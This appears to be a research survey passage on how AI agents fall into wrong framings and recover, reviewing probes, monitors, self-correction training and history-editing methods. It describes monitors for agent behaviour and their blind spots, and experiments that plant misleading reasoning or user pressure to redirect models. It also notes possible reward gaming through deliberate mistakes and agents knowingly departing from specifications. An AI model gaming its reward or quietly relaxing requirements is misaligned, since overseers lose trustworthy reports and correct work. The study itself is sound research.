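Li and colleagues looked for internal signs that a particular earlier reply had affected the result. In Qwen3-14B, they compared original conversations with versions in which they had used Turn Surgery to replace one reply with "Acknowledged". They measured the hidden states at the end of each later user message, which was worded identically in both versions.

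Replacements that improved the result changed the direction of the later hidden states slightly more than replacements that made no difference. The average gap between replacements in the same conversation was only 0.003, on a scale where 0 means the direction is unchanged. Pooling all tasks without balancing them reversed the gap, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks.

The signs of a helpful replacement differed by task. On Python problems, helpful replacements produced clearly larger changes in hidden states. On commands to other software, they shifted how much attention the model paid to its earlier replies, meaning how heavily it drew on them. Neither sign was clear for table captions in the main sample. The attention a reply originally received didn't distinguish the helpful replacements in any of the three tasks.

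The researchers also put the original hidden states back into the edited conversations, one layer at a time, to see whether the benefit disappeared. On table captions, the effects varied across layers in a somewhat similar way in two sets of conversations, but the effects in the second set couldn't be distinguished from zero.

Even a consistent sign would be hard to use as a warning. The main comparison left out replacements that made the result worse, so a large internal change might only mean that the reply affected the result, whether it helped or hurt. Measuring the change also requires replacing the reply and rerunning the conversation.

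### Which explanations the measurements favour

The role direction is the best internal evidence that a model treats text in its own turn differently. It supports the explanation that models favour their own choices, though the position of the text may matter as much as who wrote it. The separate effect of "Wait" fits the explanation that models can correct themselves but have little practice in starting to.

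Okcu and colleagues provide evidence that reasoning already in the context can affect a model's choice more than the situation it is supposed to describe. They gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. When forced to choose a move, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the one that matched the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the one it had originally made in the grid it was shown. This fits the idea that a model treats its earlier text as evidence, although the experiment didn't test whether text by another author would have the same effect.

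Adding a single sentence could also change the model's choice. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its preferred move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. Most of their edits to hidden states had little effect. The researchers added the claim whether or not it was true, so a sentence like this could also make the model switch from a correct move to a wrong one.

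As the HotpotQA results illustrate, runs that read the same evidence often behave alike, so persistence can occur without any special attachment to an early interpretation.

### What a monitor could detect

A monitor based on Mehta and Datta's measure could identify questions on which an agent's behaviour is likely to vary. With three partial runs per question, it reached an AUROC of 0.81. That figure appears to come from an easier version of the test, which compares only the most and least stable fifths of the questions. Comparing the retrieved documents might work as well and wouldn't need access to hidden states.

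In a single run, a probe may detect that a model has reached an answer it hasn't yet written, or that it would reject its answer if asked. Researchers have shown this mainly for multiple-choice and short factual questions, where they could train the probe on a known set of answers or verdicts, but the possible framings of a task don't form a fixed list.

None of these monitors could be relied on to catch a misreading that every run shares. If an agent took "mismatching" to mean "matching" in all ten runs, it would reach for the red bowl each time, and its hidden states would probably be very similar across runs. A monitor could show that the agent had settled on a plan, but someone would still have to compare that plan with the instruction to find the error.

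## Training models to go back on their own reasoning

Researchers can train the model to revise its own reasoning instead of watching for a wrong plan from outside. Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 correction traces, as described earlier, and it learned a fairly general habit of correcting itself. Most work of this kind trains models to revise an answer or a step, but an agent that read "mismatching" as "matching" would have to revise its reading of the task. It isn't clear that the same habit covers that.

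### Learning to revise an answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems and then answer each one again. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error "because of lack of understanding of the question", but not whether its first answer was right. Before any training, the second answers were worse than the first.

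An obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate cases in which it corrected itself. The researchers tried several versions of this and compared them with their own method, SCoRe. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitate the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
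| The same, plus cases with two right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus cases with two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections learns to change its answer but doesn't learn when to keep it. Adding examples in which the first and revised answers were both right nearly eliminated changes from right answers to wrong ones, but it also halved the number of corrections in one version and eliminated them in the other.

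Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation works poorly. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, and the trained model makes different ones. In one test, the trained model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. Second, a model can do well on the training examples by giving its best answer on the first try and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts and rewards correct answers, avoids the first problem but not the second.

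SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents it from simply improving the first answer and repeating it. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. If the bonus also counted towards the first answer, a model could raise its reward by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. The first answers became more accurate, so there is no sign that this happened.

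SCoRe's second answers were right 23 percentage points more often than the original model's. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On these problems, the model mainly learned to keep its right answers. On programming problems, a model trained the same way did learn to make more corrections, turning 15.2% of its programs from wrong to right, compared with 7.9% before training. These results cover errors of every kind, so they don't show whether either model learned to reread the question.

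### How a reward for the final answer teaches "wait"

SCoRe needs a second request to trigger a revision. Reasoning models revise while they are still working towards their first answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a model called R1-Zero learned to do this without imitating any worked solutions. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
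2. A program rewards each attempt for a right answer and for using the required format. It doesn't grade the reasoning.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive A more likely and the text of those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the right format. Each right attempt then has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the word "wait" appears in three right attempts and three wrong ones, the total push on it is 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 3.5, so the model will write "wait" more often. If it appears in one right attempt and three wrong ones, which is a quarter of each group, the pushes cancel. The reward therefore makes "wait" more common only if the model already writes it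 occasionally and it appears in a larger share of right attempts than of wrong ones.

A model can't learn to go back on its own reasoning by imitating only polished, correct solutions, because they contain no wrong turns. The examples don't show what should follow a mistake, so after making one the model will probably just continue. R1-Zero's own attempts did contain wrong turns, and those attempts would usually earn the reward only if they recovered. Imitation can work if the examples include recoveries. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, and these "distilled" models also stop and reconsider.

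During training, R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and rose sharply after step 8,000. Some of the increase may reflect longer answers, especially since DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished model's reasoning, lists "alternatively" as another common sign that the model is reconsidering.

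In DeepSeek's best-known example, R1-Zero is solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and calls this "an aha moment". It then returns to the same equation and again starts by squaring both sides. The model reconsiders its derivation but has no reason to reconsider the question, which it read correctly.

The method allows a model to use "wait" to reconsider its reading of the question as well as its derivation. An attempt that solves the wrong problem also gets the wrong answer, so the reward would favour rereading the question if the model often misread it and rereading helped. This doesn't establish whether models learn to reread from ordinary maths problems.

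### Solving a slightly different question

The most direct test is *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), who used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. One question gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial p at six points and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. For each question, they prepared passages of unhelpful reasoning, which they call thoughts.

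| Type of thought | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambles about solving the problem step by step, with no details |
| Irrelevant | Answers a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Looks for p(6) of a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | Looks for p(8) but gets 1/9 |

The misdirecting thoughts are the closest to a wrong framing. The researchers made them by having OpenAI's o4-mini change each question slightly so that it had a different answer, then having a distilled R1 model reason about the new question. The resulting reasoning can be competent, but it addresses a question the user didn't ask.

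Yang and colleagues first tested whether five distilled R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could recognise these thoughts as unhelpful. For the misdirecting and irrelevant thoughts, they asked the models whether the reasoning had solved the given question or a different one. Most models usually answered correctly, and larger models did better. Misdirecting thoughts were somewhat harder to recognise than irrelevant ones, and incorrect thoughts were much harder.

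This makes recognition look a little easier than it is, because the request specified exactly what kind of fault to look for. Every thought paired with this request was also about a different question, so a model that always answered "different" would have scored 100%.

The researchers then planted each thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Without a planted thought, every model solved more than 70% of the questions. Every type of thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it most. So the models could often recognise that a passage answered a different question but still continue it when it appeared as their own reasoning.

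A full-length misdirecting thought usually ends with a final answer, so the model can stop there and report it. Thoughts cut to their first tenth did less harm. An agent's situation resembles the shortened case early in a run and the full-length case near the end, when the work looks finished.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the 30 successes, the model realised during its reasoning that it was answering the wrong question, and in one case it wrote, "I must have misread it." In another nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and the other five were lucky guesses. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped to re-evaluate at least once, but it only checked its work on the wrong question.

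Larger models did worse with these short irrelevant thoughts. The smallest distilled model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Greater skill at reasoning may therefore make a model better at continuing whatever reasoning is in its context.

The researchers also tried two kinds of reminder. Telling the models that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes, and asking them to look for any, changed accuracy by between −0.05 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the planted thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Even with that increase, accuracy for the first two types was at most about half of what the models achieved without a planted thought.

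The two reminders differed in position as well as wording. The instruction came before the planted thought, which could be very long, while "But wait" came immediately after it. The timing of a reminder may therefore matter more than its wording.

The models in this experiment are small and old by current standards, and the distilled ones learned to reason by imitation. The models also hadn't written the planted thoughts themselves. The researchers planted no correct thoughts, so "But wait" might also make the models abandon good reasoning.

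### Teaching a model where to return

A model that writes "wait" still has to decide how far back to go. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, train this decision directly with a method called Pyligent. At each step, the model can continue, give a final answer or backtrack to a numbered earlier step. The training works as follows:

1. The model imitates correct solutions, which teaches it the format and some sensible steps.
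2. It explores from various points in these solutions, and a program checks every step it takes.
3. When a branch fails, the program finds the last step before the branch went wrong. This becomes a training example whose correct output is to backtrack to that step and give the reason.
4. The model trains on successful and failed branches, and the cycle repeats.

Exploration starts near the end of a solution, where little can go wrong, and gradually moves towards the beginning. When the trained model backtracks, the software deletes the failed branch from the context and can leave a short note in its place on what the model tried and why it failed, so that the model doesn't repeat the mistake.

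Beresnev and colleagues built one test for this skill. The model has to find a route through a network but is shown only the moves available from its current position, so it may reach a dead end several moves after the wrong turn. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 3.8% of these problems after training to imitate correct solutions and 76.5% after training with Pyligent. With Pyligent, 47.7% of its backtracks returned to exactly the right step, compared with 23.2% after imitation alone.

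The comparison is somewhat uneven because the correct solutions contained no backtracks. It shows that the model needs examples of failed branches, but not how much the exact return point matters. Comparing against a model trained to backtrack to randomly chosen earlier steps would separate the two effects.

The gains were smaller on more familiar puzzles. On a mixture of easy and hard 4×4 Sudokus, a larger model solved 82% after Pyligent and 65% after imitation. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, it solved 50% after Pyligent and 29% after imitation. (The paper's abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but its results table implies 21.) Backtracking helped with only about 11% of the Blocksworld problems that the model solved after Pyligent but not after imitation, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better forward moves.

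Better backtracking also doesn't guarantee more solutions. When the researchers tripled the training on failed branches in Sudoku, the model chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles. It still had to find a better continuation from there.

### Rewinding the environment

Deleting text from the context is enough for a Sudoku, but an agent may also have moved objects or changed files. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewind its environment too. When the agent judges that it is not making progress, it picks an earlier state and writes a short reflection on what it has learned. The software then restores the environment to that state and cuts the history back to the same point, but keeps the reflection.

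Their method, ReTRAIL, trains actions and reflections separately. For actions, it compares different continuations from the same state and favours those that went better. For reflections, it measures how far the agent got before and after rewinding:

$$r^{\text{reflection}} = v^{\text{after}} - v^{\text{before}}$$

If the abandoned branch completed one subgoal and the new one completes three from the same starting point, the reflection gets a reward of 2. If the agent gets stuck in the same way after reflecting, the reward is zero.

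Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four kinds of task. The table shows the percentage solved. An attempt ends when the agent does something irreversible, such as stepping on a mine. The last column shows results when the agent has up to three attempts and carries its reflections over from one to the next.

| Task | No rewinding | Rewinding, one attempt | Rewinding, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
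| MineSweeper | 58.8 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 76.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| ALFWorld | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 |

Without this training, a few agents improved when they could rewind, but most gained little or got worse. For example, an agent trained by the same basic method as R1-Zero scored 54.6% on MineSweeper without rewinding and 51.6% with it.

The large gain on MineSweeper may come partly from using the same board for all three attempts, since an agent that hits a mine knows where it is the next time. But the best competing method could also rewind, reflect and make up to three attempts, and it reached only 70.8%, so ReTRAIL's agent seems to have made better use of these options. Its reflections were also more useful than the raw record of the abandoned branch, which gave only 69.7% when the researchers kept that instead. This fits the evidence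 from conversations that old work can be more useful as a summary than in full.

A reflection can also preserve a misreading, as Gemini's notes did with the Tea. If the agent with the red block rewinds and carries over the lesson "approach the red bowl from above", the block is back on the table but the agent still has the wrong framing. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not be able to rewind outside a simulation. Although a harness can restore files, it can't reverse the effects of a message that someone has already read.

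### Recovery from dead ends, and undo options that go unused

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to improve recovery even when nobody trains it as a separate skill. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had only imitated solutions with the same models after reinforcement learning on final answers. At about 2,500 dead ends in mazes, where the only useful move was to reverse the previous one, the average probability of reversing rose from 0.007 to 0.154 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.065 to 0.169 for SmolLM3-3B.

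The relative gains are large, but the final probabilities are low. At 1,824 of the dead ends, the trained Qwen3-8B still gave the right move a probability of zero.

Saha and colleagues also took partial solutions to maths problems and inserted a step from a different problem. After reinforcement learning, the share of cases where the model still reached the right answer rose by 5.5% for Qwen3-8B and 4.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Two other comparisons showed gains of 7.4% and 29.1%, but those models had received either imitation learning or reinforcement learning, not both, so the gains don't isolate the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

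The same training made the models less varied. When the researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in maths solutions, the trained models took fewer distinct approaches. In mazes, blocking illegal moves raised the success rate of the imitation-trained Qwen3-8B to 62.6%, but raised the success rate of the version with reinforcement learning to only 39.2%. The second model had learned to avoid walls, but it explored fewer of the remaining routes. A similar narrowing could make reframing harder, because an agent that drops one reading of its task needs another to replace it, but nobody has tested this.

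In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) let eight open models undo moves in Spatial-Gym, their set of puzzles in which the model draws a path across a grid while obeying rules, such as passing through every dot. This option raised the accuracy of several weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The stronger models rarely undid moves, and some did worse when they could. GPT-OSS 120B, the best model, solved 16.0% of the puzzles without the option and 10.2% with it, although it reached the end of the path more often with the option (94% instead of 85%).

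Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers and discourages self-correction, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that a dead end in the puzzle is obvious, because no legal moves remain, while a path that breaks a rule can still reach the end, where it fails. Models also tended to undo moves to shorten their paths instead of exploring other routes. Undoing moves therefore helped them get out of dead ends but didn't fix the rule violations that decided their scores.

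### Returning to an earlier step or changing the goal

Pyligent, ReTRAIL, the mazes and Spatial-Gym all keep the goal fixed. The agent knows it must fill the grid, reach the exit or avoid the mines, and it backtracks because its current path doesn't achieve that. A wrong framing changes what counts as a dead end. If an agent thinks the colours should match, putting the red block in the red bowl looks like success, so it has no reason to backtrack. If it does backtrack because the block slips, it will probably go back only as far as the grasp.

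An agent that has misread its task would need to return to the instruction. In principle, Pyligent could teach this by treating the agent's reading of the instruction as the first step and marking that step as the place to return to when the reading is wrong. That would require training tasks that are easy to misread and a checker that can detect wrong readings. Beresnev and colleagues had exact checkers for all their tasks, and they warn that their results may not carry over to tasks where checking is weaker or ambiguous.

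None of these studies shows that practice at returning to earlier steps makes a model better at revising its goal. Yang and colleagues tested something close to a wrong framing, but they didn't compare the same model before and after training in backtracking. Saha and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and after training their models recovered more often from a step that belonged to a different problem. This result comes closest to evidence of transfer, but the misleading step was a single interruption in an otherwise sound solution, and the model had already been working on the right question.

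The failures that Yang and colleagues inspected are a reason to doubt that transfer happens by itself, since those models already had the habit of reconsidering but mostly used it while still answering the wrong question. Training on misread instructions might extend the habit to the question itself. The training data would also need many cases in which the first reading was right, because when Kumar and colleagues trained a model only on successful corrections, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before the training.

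## Changing the prompt, the history or the reviewer

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads. The smallest change is to keep the agent's history and add a message asking it to check its work. The largest is to give the finished product to a reviewer who sees none of the history. Between these, software can delete part of the history, such as a failed command, a mistaken assumption or everything the agent wrote. Deleting more of the history removes more of the misreading, but also more useful work.

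### Asking the model to check itself

Intrinsic self-correction means a model revising its answer without any new information from outside. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of it, found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers for problems and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions often sound relevant, and asking for a review may have nudged the model towards one of them.

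Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same method, but Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed several of them to flawed comparisons. In some papers, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions this way, because it could no longer change a right answer. In another paper, on a writing task, the request for a revision described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated that test, revising raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. Putting the fuller description into the original prompt raised it to 81.8, and a revision after that lowered it to 75.1. A clearer original prompt may therefore be the easiest way to prevent a wrong framing, if someone can guess what the agent will misread.

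Newer models gain more from reviewing their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false to make a long formula true. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. The review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

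The gains were smaller and less consistent where answers are hard to check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it changed about three-quarters of its initially correct answers, many of which were probably lucky guesses. In Codenames, a game in which one player's clue should lead another to certain words, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't using the second look to judge the first clue. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

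Stav and colleagues didn't compare a second look with other uses of the same computing time, and that comparison can matter. When Huang, Chen and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems, the copies got 83.0% right with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2% right. But a vote wouldn't help an agent that misreads its task the same way every time.

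An agent can fail to catch its own misreading of an instruction, even when the error seems checkable against the text. If it still takes "mismatching" to mean "matching" when it checks its work, it will accept the red bowl.

### What a second look does to right answers

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted corrections and false reversals separately in 29 open models. Asking for a revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

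Even a large gain can hide many reversals. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers on school maths and spoiled 44 right ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. It had started with only 230 right answers, so it overturned 19.1% of them. (Getting 230 of 1,319 problems right is surprisingly poor for this model, so some of the gain may come from fixing badly formatted answers.)

The change in accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and H the share of right answers that it overturns. Then

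$$\Delta = (1-p)\,R - p\,H$$

As an invented example, suppose an agent frames its task correctly in 95 runs out of 100, and a request to reconsider corrects half of the wrong framings but overturns 5% of the right ones. The request would correct 2.5 runs and spoil 4.75. To avoid doing more harm than good, it would have to overturn no more than 2.6% of the right framings. Zhang describes six combinations of model and test in detail, and the model overturned that small a share of its right answers in only one.

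Stronger wording makes this worse. Zhang tried five versions of the request on 11 models, using the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral version lowered it least. Versions that pushed the model to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% on the reading questions without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the classifier decided. But on the questions about causes, Qwen3-Coder 30B stayed at 56.1% when a classifier decided, compared with 83.7% when it always revised. These results are exploratory, because Zhang couldn't confirm that every classifier was tested on examples it hadn't seen in training.

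### Reopening choices without asking about mistakes

An agent that looks for its own mistakes judges them by the same premises that produced them, so it will probably accept a choice it accepted before. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes SATISFIX, a method that tries to avoid this problem.

They focus on a failure they call specification satisficing, in which the agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then settles on another that doesn't, for a reason it finds good enough. One of their tasks involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The agent had to write a function that uses new data to repair fields that failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted properly. DeepSeek V4 Flash first planned to apply the new data only to the failed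 fields. It then decided to merge all the data, which could overwrite good fields, and wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of the 69 tests, so it failed the task.

SATISFIX steps in just before the agent writes any code:

1. The agent receives a message that claims to come from the people who wrote the task and might revise it. The message asks where the agent decided to handle a requirement differently from the text, and why.
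2. The next message admits that the first one didn't come from those people and confirms that the task is unchanged. It asks the agent to list the alternatives to each reported choice and to plan how to check them against the task description, without deciding anything yet.
3. A last message tells the agent to carry out the checks, settle each choice and finish the task.

An agent acting as an adviser can report a departure from the text without having to regard it as an error. On the cattrs task, the agent reported that its choice "violates a strict reading" of the requirement, then went back to its original plan and passed all 69 tests.

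On 113 long programming tasks, SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 53.3% to 57.1% and Qwen3.8 27B from 42.3% to 47.8%. The method increased Luna's cost per task from $0.64 to $0.90. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises and revises its work over several rounds, cost $2.02 per task and reached 46.2%.

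Wang and Zhang also removed parts of the method, running each version once with Luna:

| Version | Tasks solved, of 113 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 56 |
| Choices reported but not reopened | 54 |
| Ordinary request to check for mistakes, with the task description repeated | 50 |
| Same questions without the adviser role | 49 |
| No intervention | 49 |

The adviser role seems to account for most of the improvement. Rereading the task description isn't enough by itself, since the ordinary check included rereading and led to only one more solved task than no intervention. Luna's results varied by about three tasks from run to run, so the two-task gain from reopening the choices could be chance.

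Reopening choices can also disrupt a plan. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more doubtful choices in 36 tasks. It solved 44% of them with SATISFIX and 54% without it, but that difference is only three or four tasks and may not be real. When it reported one or two doubtful choices, it solved 68% with SATISFIX and 51% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that an agent benefits less when much of its plan depends on the choices it has to reopen.

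The main limitation for wrong framings is that an agent can only report a departure it is aware of. If the agent with the block noticed "mismatching" and decided that the user can't have meant it, SATISFIX would reveal this. If the agent misread it as "matching", it would have nothing to report, and the method would send it back to work. The method also begins with a false statement about who is writing, and Wang and Zhang didn't measure whether this changes how agents treat later messages.

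### Taking back a false claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared instructions that leave the history in place with changes to the history itself. The experiment used seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two tests, which makes 14 pairs of model and test. In each conversation, the user insisted more and more strongly on a particular wrong answer. A recovery step followed, and Shnaidman measured how much of the user's influence remained:

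$$\text{gap} = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{after recovery}) - P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{no pressure})$$

A pair counted as recovered only if its average gap was at most 0.025, its accuracy was no more than one point below normal, and three other measures of the model's answers were close to normal.

| Recovery step | History the model still reads | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
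| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | All | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | All | 2 |
| A system message warns about the claim | All | 2 |
| The model verifies its answer | All | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | Summary | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | Reconstruction | 12 |
| The software deletes the conversation | None | 14 |

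The strict standard makes the instructions look weaker than they are. On a test of common misconceptions, user pressure raised the probability that Qwen2.5 7B gave to the wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.93. A plain request to ignore the user's claim brought it back to 0.11. On a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning, the same request left the probability at 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B.

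Removing only the strongest messages reduced the user's influence but did not eliminate it. In five pairs where much of that influence had remained, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the strongest message and 0.28 without the two strongest. It fell to zero only after Shnaidman removed every message in which the user pushed for the wrong answer.

This experiment favors deletion, because deletion leaves the model with almost the same prompt as in the condition without pressure. The questions also don't depend on the conversation, so the model loses no information it needs. But deleting an agent's history might remove test results, file locations and the user's later corrections.

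Shnaidman then kept the whole history and added trusted evidence about the question. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after a plain request to ignore the claim, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. The evidence came from the answer key, so this is an upper limit on what an agent could achieve with evidence it had to find and check itself. The result still shows that a model can use a good correction despite a misleading history. In the replayed coding runs, too, a message that corrected one false claim usually led the agent to repair the related defect.

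The false claim in these conversations came from the user, whereas an agent with a wrong framing usually came up with it itself. The two cases overlap, because the histories also contained the model's own replies, and in many of them it had presumably given in to the user. Shnaidman points out that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with those replies.

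### Removing one failed step

A harness can also edit only the part of the history that records a failure. In the experiments by Gumaan described earlier, small models became more likely to write a tool call after seeing it fail. Gumaan traced the cause by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, and the failure message accounted for very little. Longer and more helpful error messages made no clear difference. But when the error message quoted the failed call, as Python's error reports often do, the models became roughly twice as likely to write that call again.

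Gumaan then let Qwen2.5 0.5B work on 24 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or setting a reminder, and changed how the harness dealt with failed calls:

| After a failed call, the harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| does the same, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
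| deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition. The model always output its most likely next word, so when the harness restored the context that had led to the failed call, the model wrote the same call again. Some randomness in word choice would weaken this effect. Restarting a misread task from scratch carries a similar risk, because an agent that gets the same ambiguous instruction with no note of what went wrong may well misread it again.

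Describing the failure and blocking the call both reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction not to repeat calls had no statistically clear effect on repetition, yet the model solved 14 tasks with it and 10 without. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for that gain. Blocking would also prevent a sensible retry after a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, which these tasks didn't test. The model is tiny, so the figures may not apply to the models people use as agents.

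### Finding the message that caused the trouble

A repair method can look for the earlier misunderstanding behind a visible failure instead of just removing the step that failed. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes one such method, Loci, which treats a conversation as a growing list of constraints on what the user wants. Suppose a user says that a flight should leave "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that it must leave before 6 p.m. Some turns later, the assistant proposes a flight and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something is wrong but not which constraint caused the problem.

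Loci considers every possible flight in turn. If a given flight were the one the user wanted, every constraint that rules it out would have to be a mistake. The probability that constraint i is wrong is therefore the total probability of the flights it excludes:

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,\big[1 - \ell_i(x)\big]$$

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants flight x, and ℓ is 1 if the constraint allows that flight and 0 if it doesn't.

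As an invented example, take constraints on time, price and airline, each with a 90% chance of being right. The user has rejected the only flight that met all three, and five flights remain. Three of them break only the time constraint, one breaks only the price constraint, and one breaks both price and airline. In a simple version of the calculation, a flight that needs one mistake gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and a flight that needs two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The probability that the time constraint is wrong is then

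$$\frac{3 \times 0.081}{4 \times 0.081 + 0.009} = \frac{0.243}{0.333} \approx 0.73$$

The figures for price and airline are 0.27 and 0.03. If the highest probability is low, Loci changes nothing. If it is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm the constraint. If it is high, Loci deletes the constraint without asking.

The researchers tested Loci on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B tried to identify an animal, food, object or place by asking yes/no questions. They counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first wrong guess:

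| Repair after a wrong guess | Average further turns |
|---|---|
| Loci, choosing between keeping, asking and deleting | 8.1 |
| Loci, always deleting | 11.1 |
| Loci, always asking | 12.0 |
| Ask about the most recent constraint first | 20.2 |
| Start again | 41.8 |

In each of the four categories, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best method that didn't use its probabilities.

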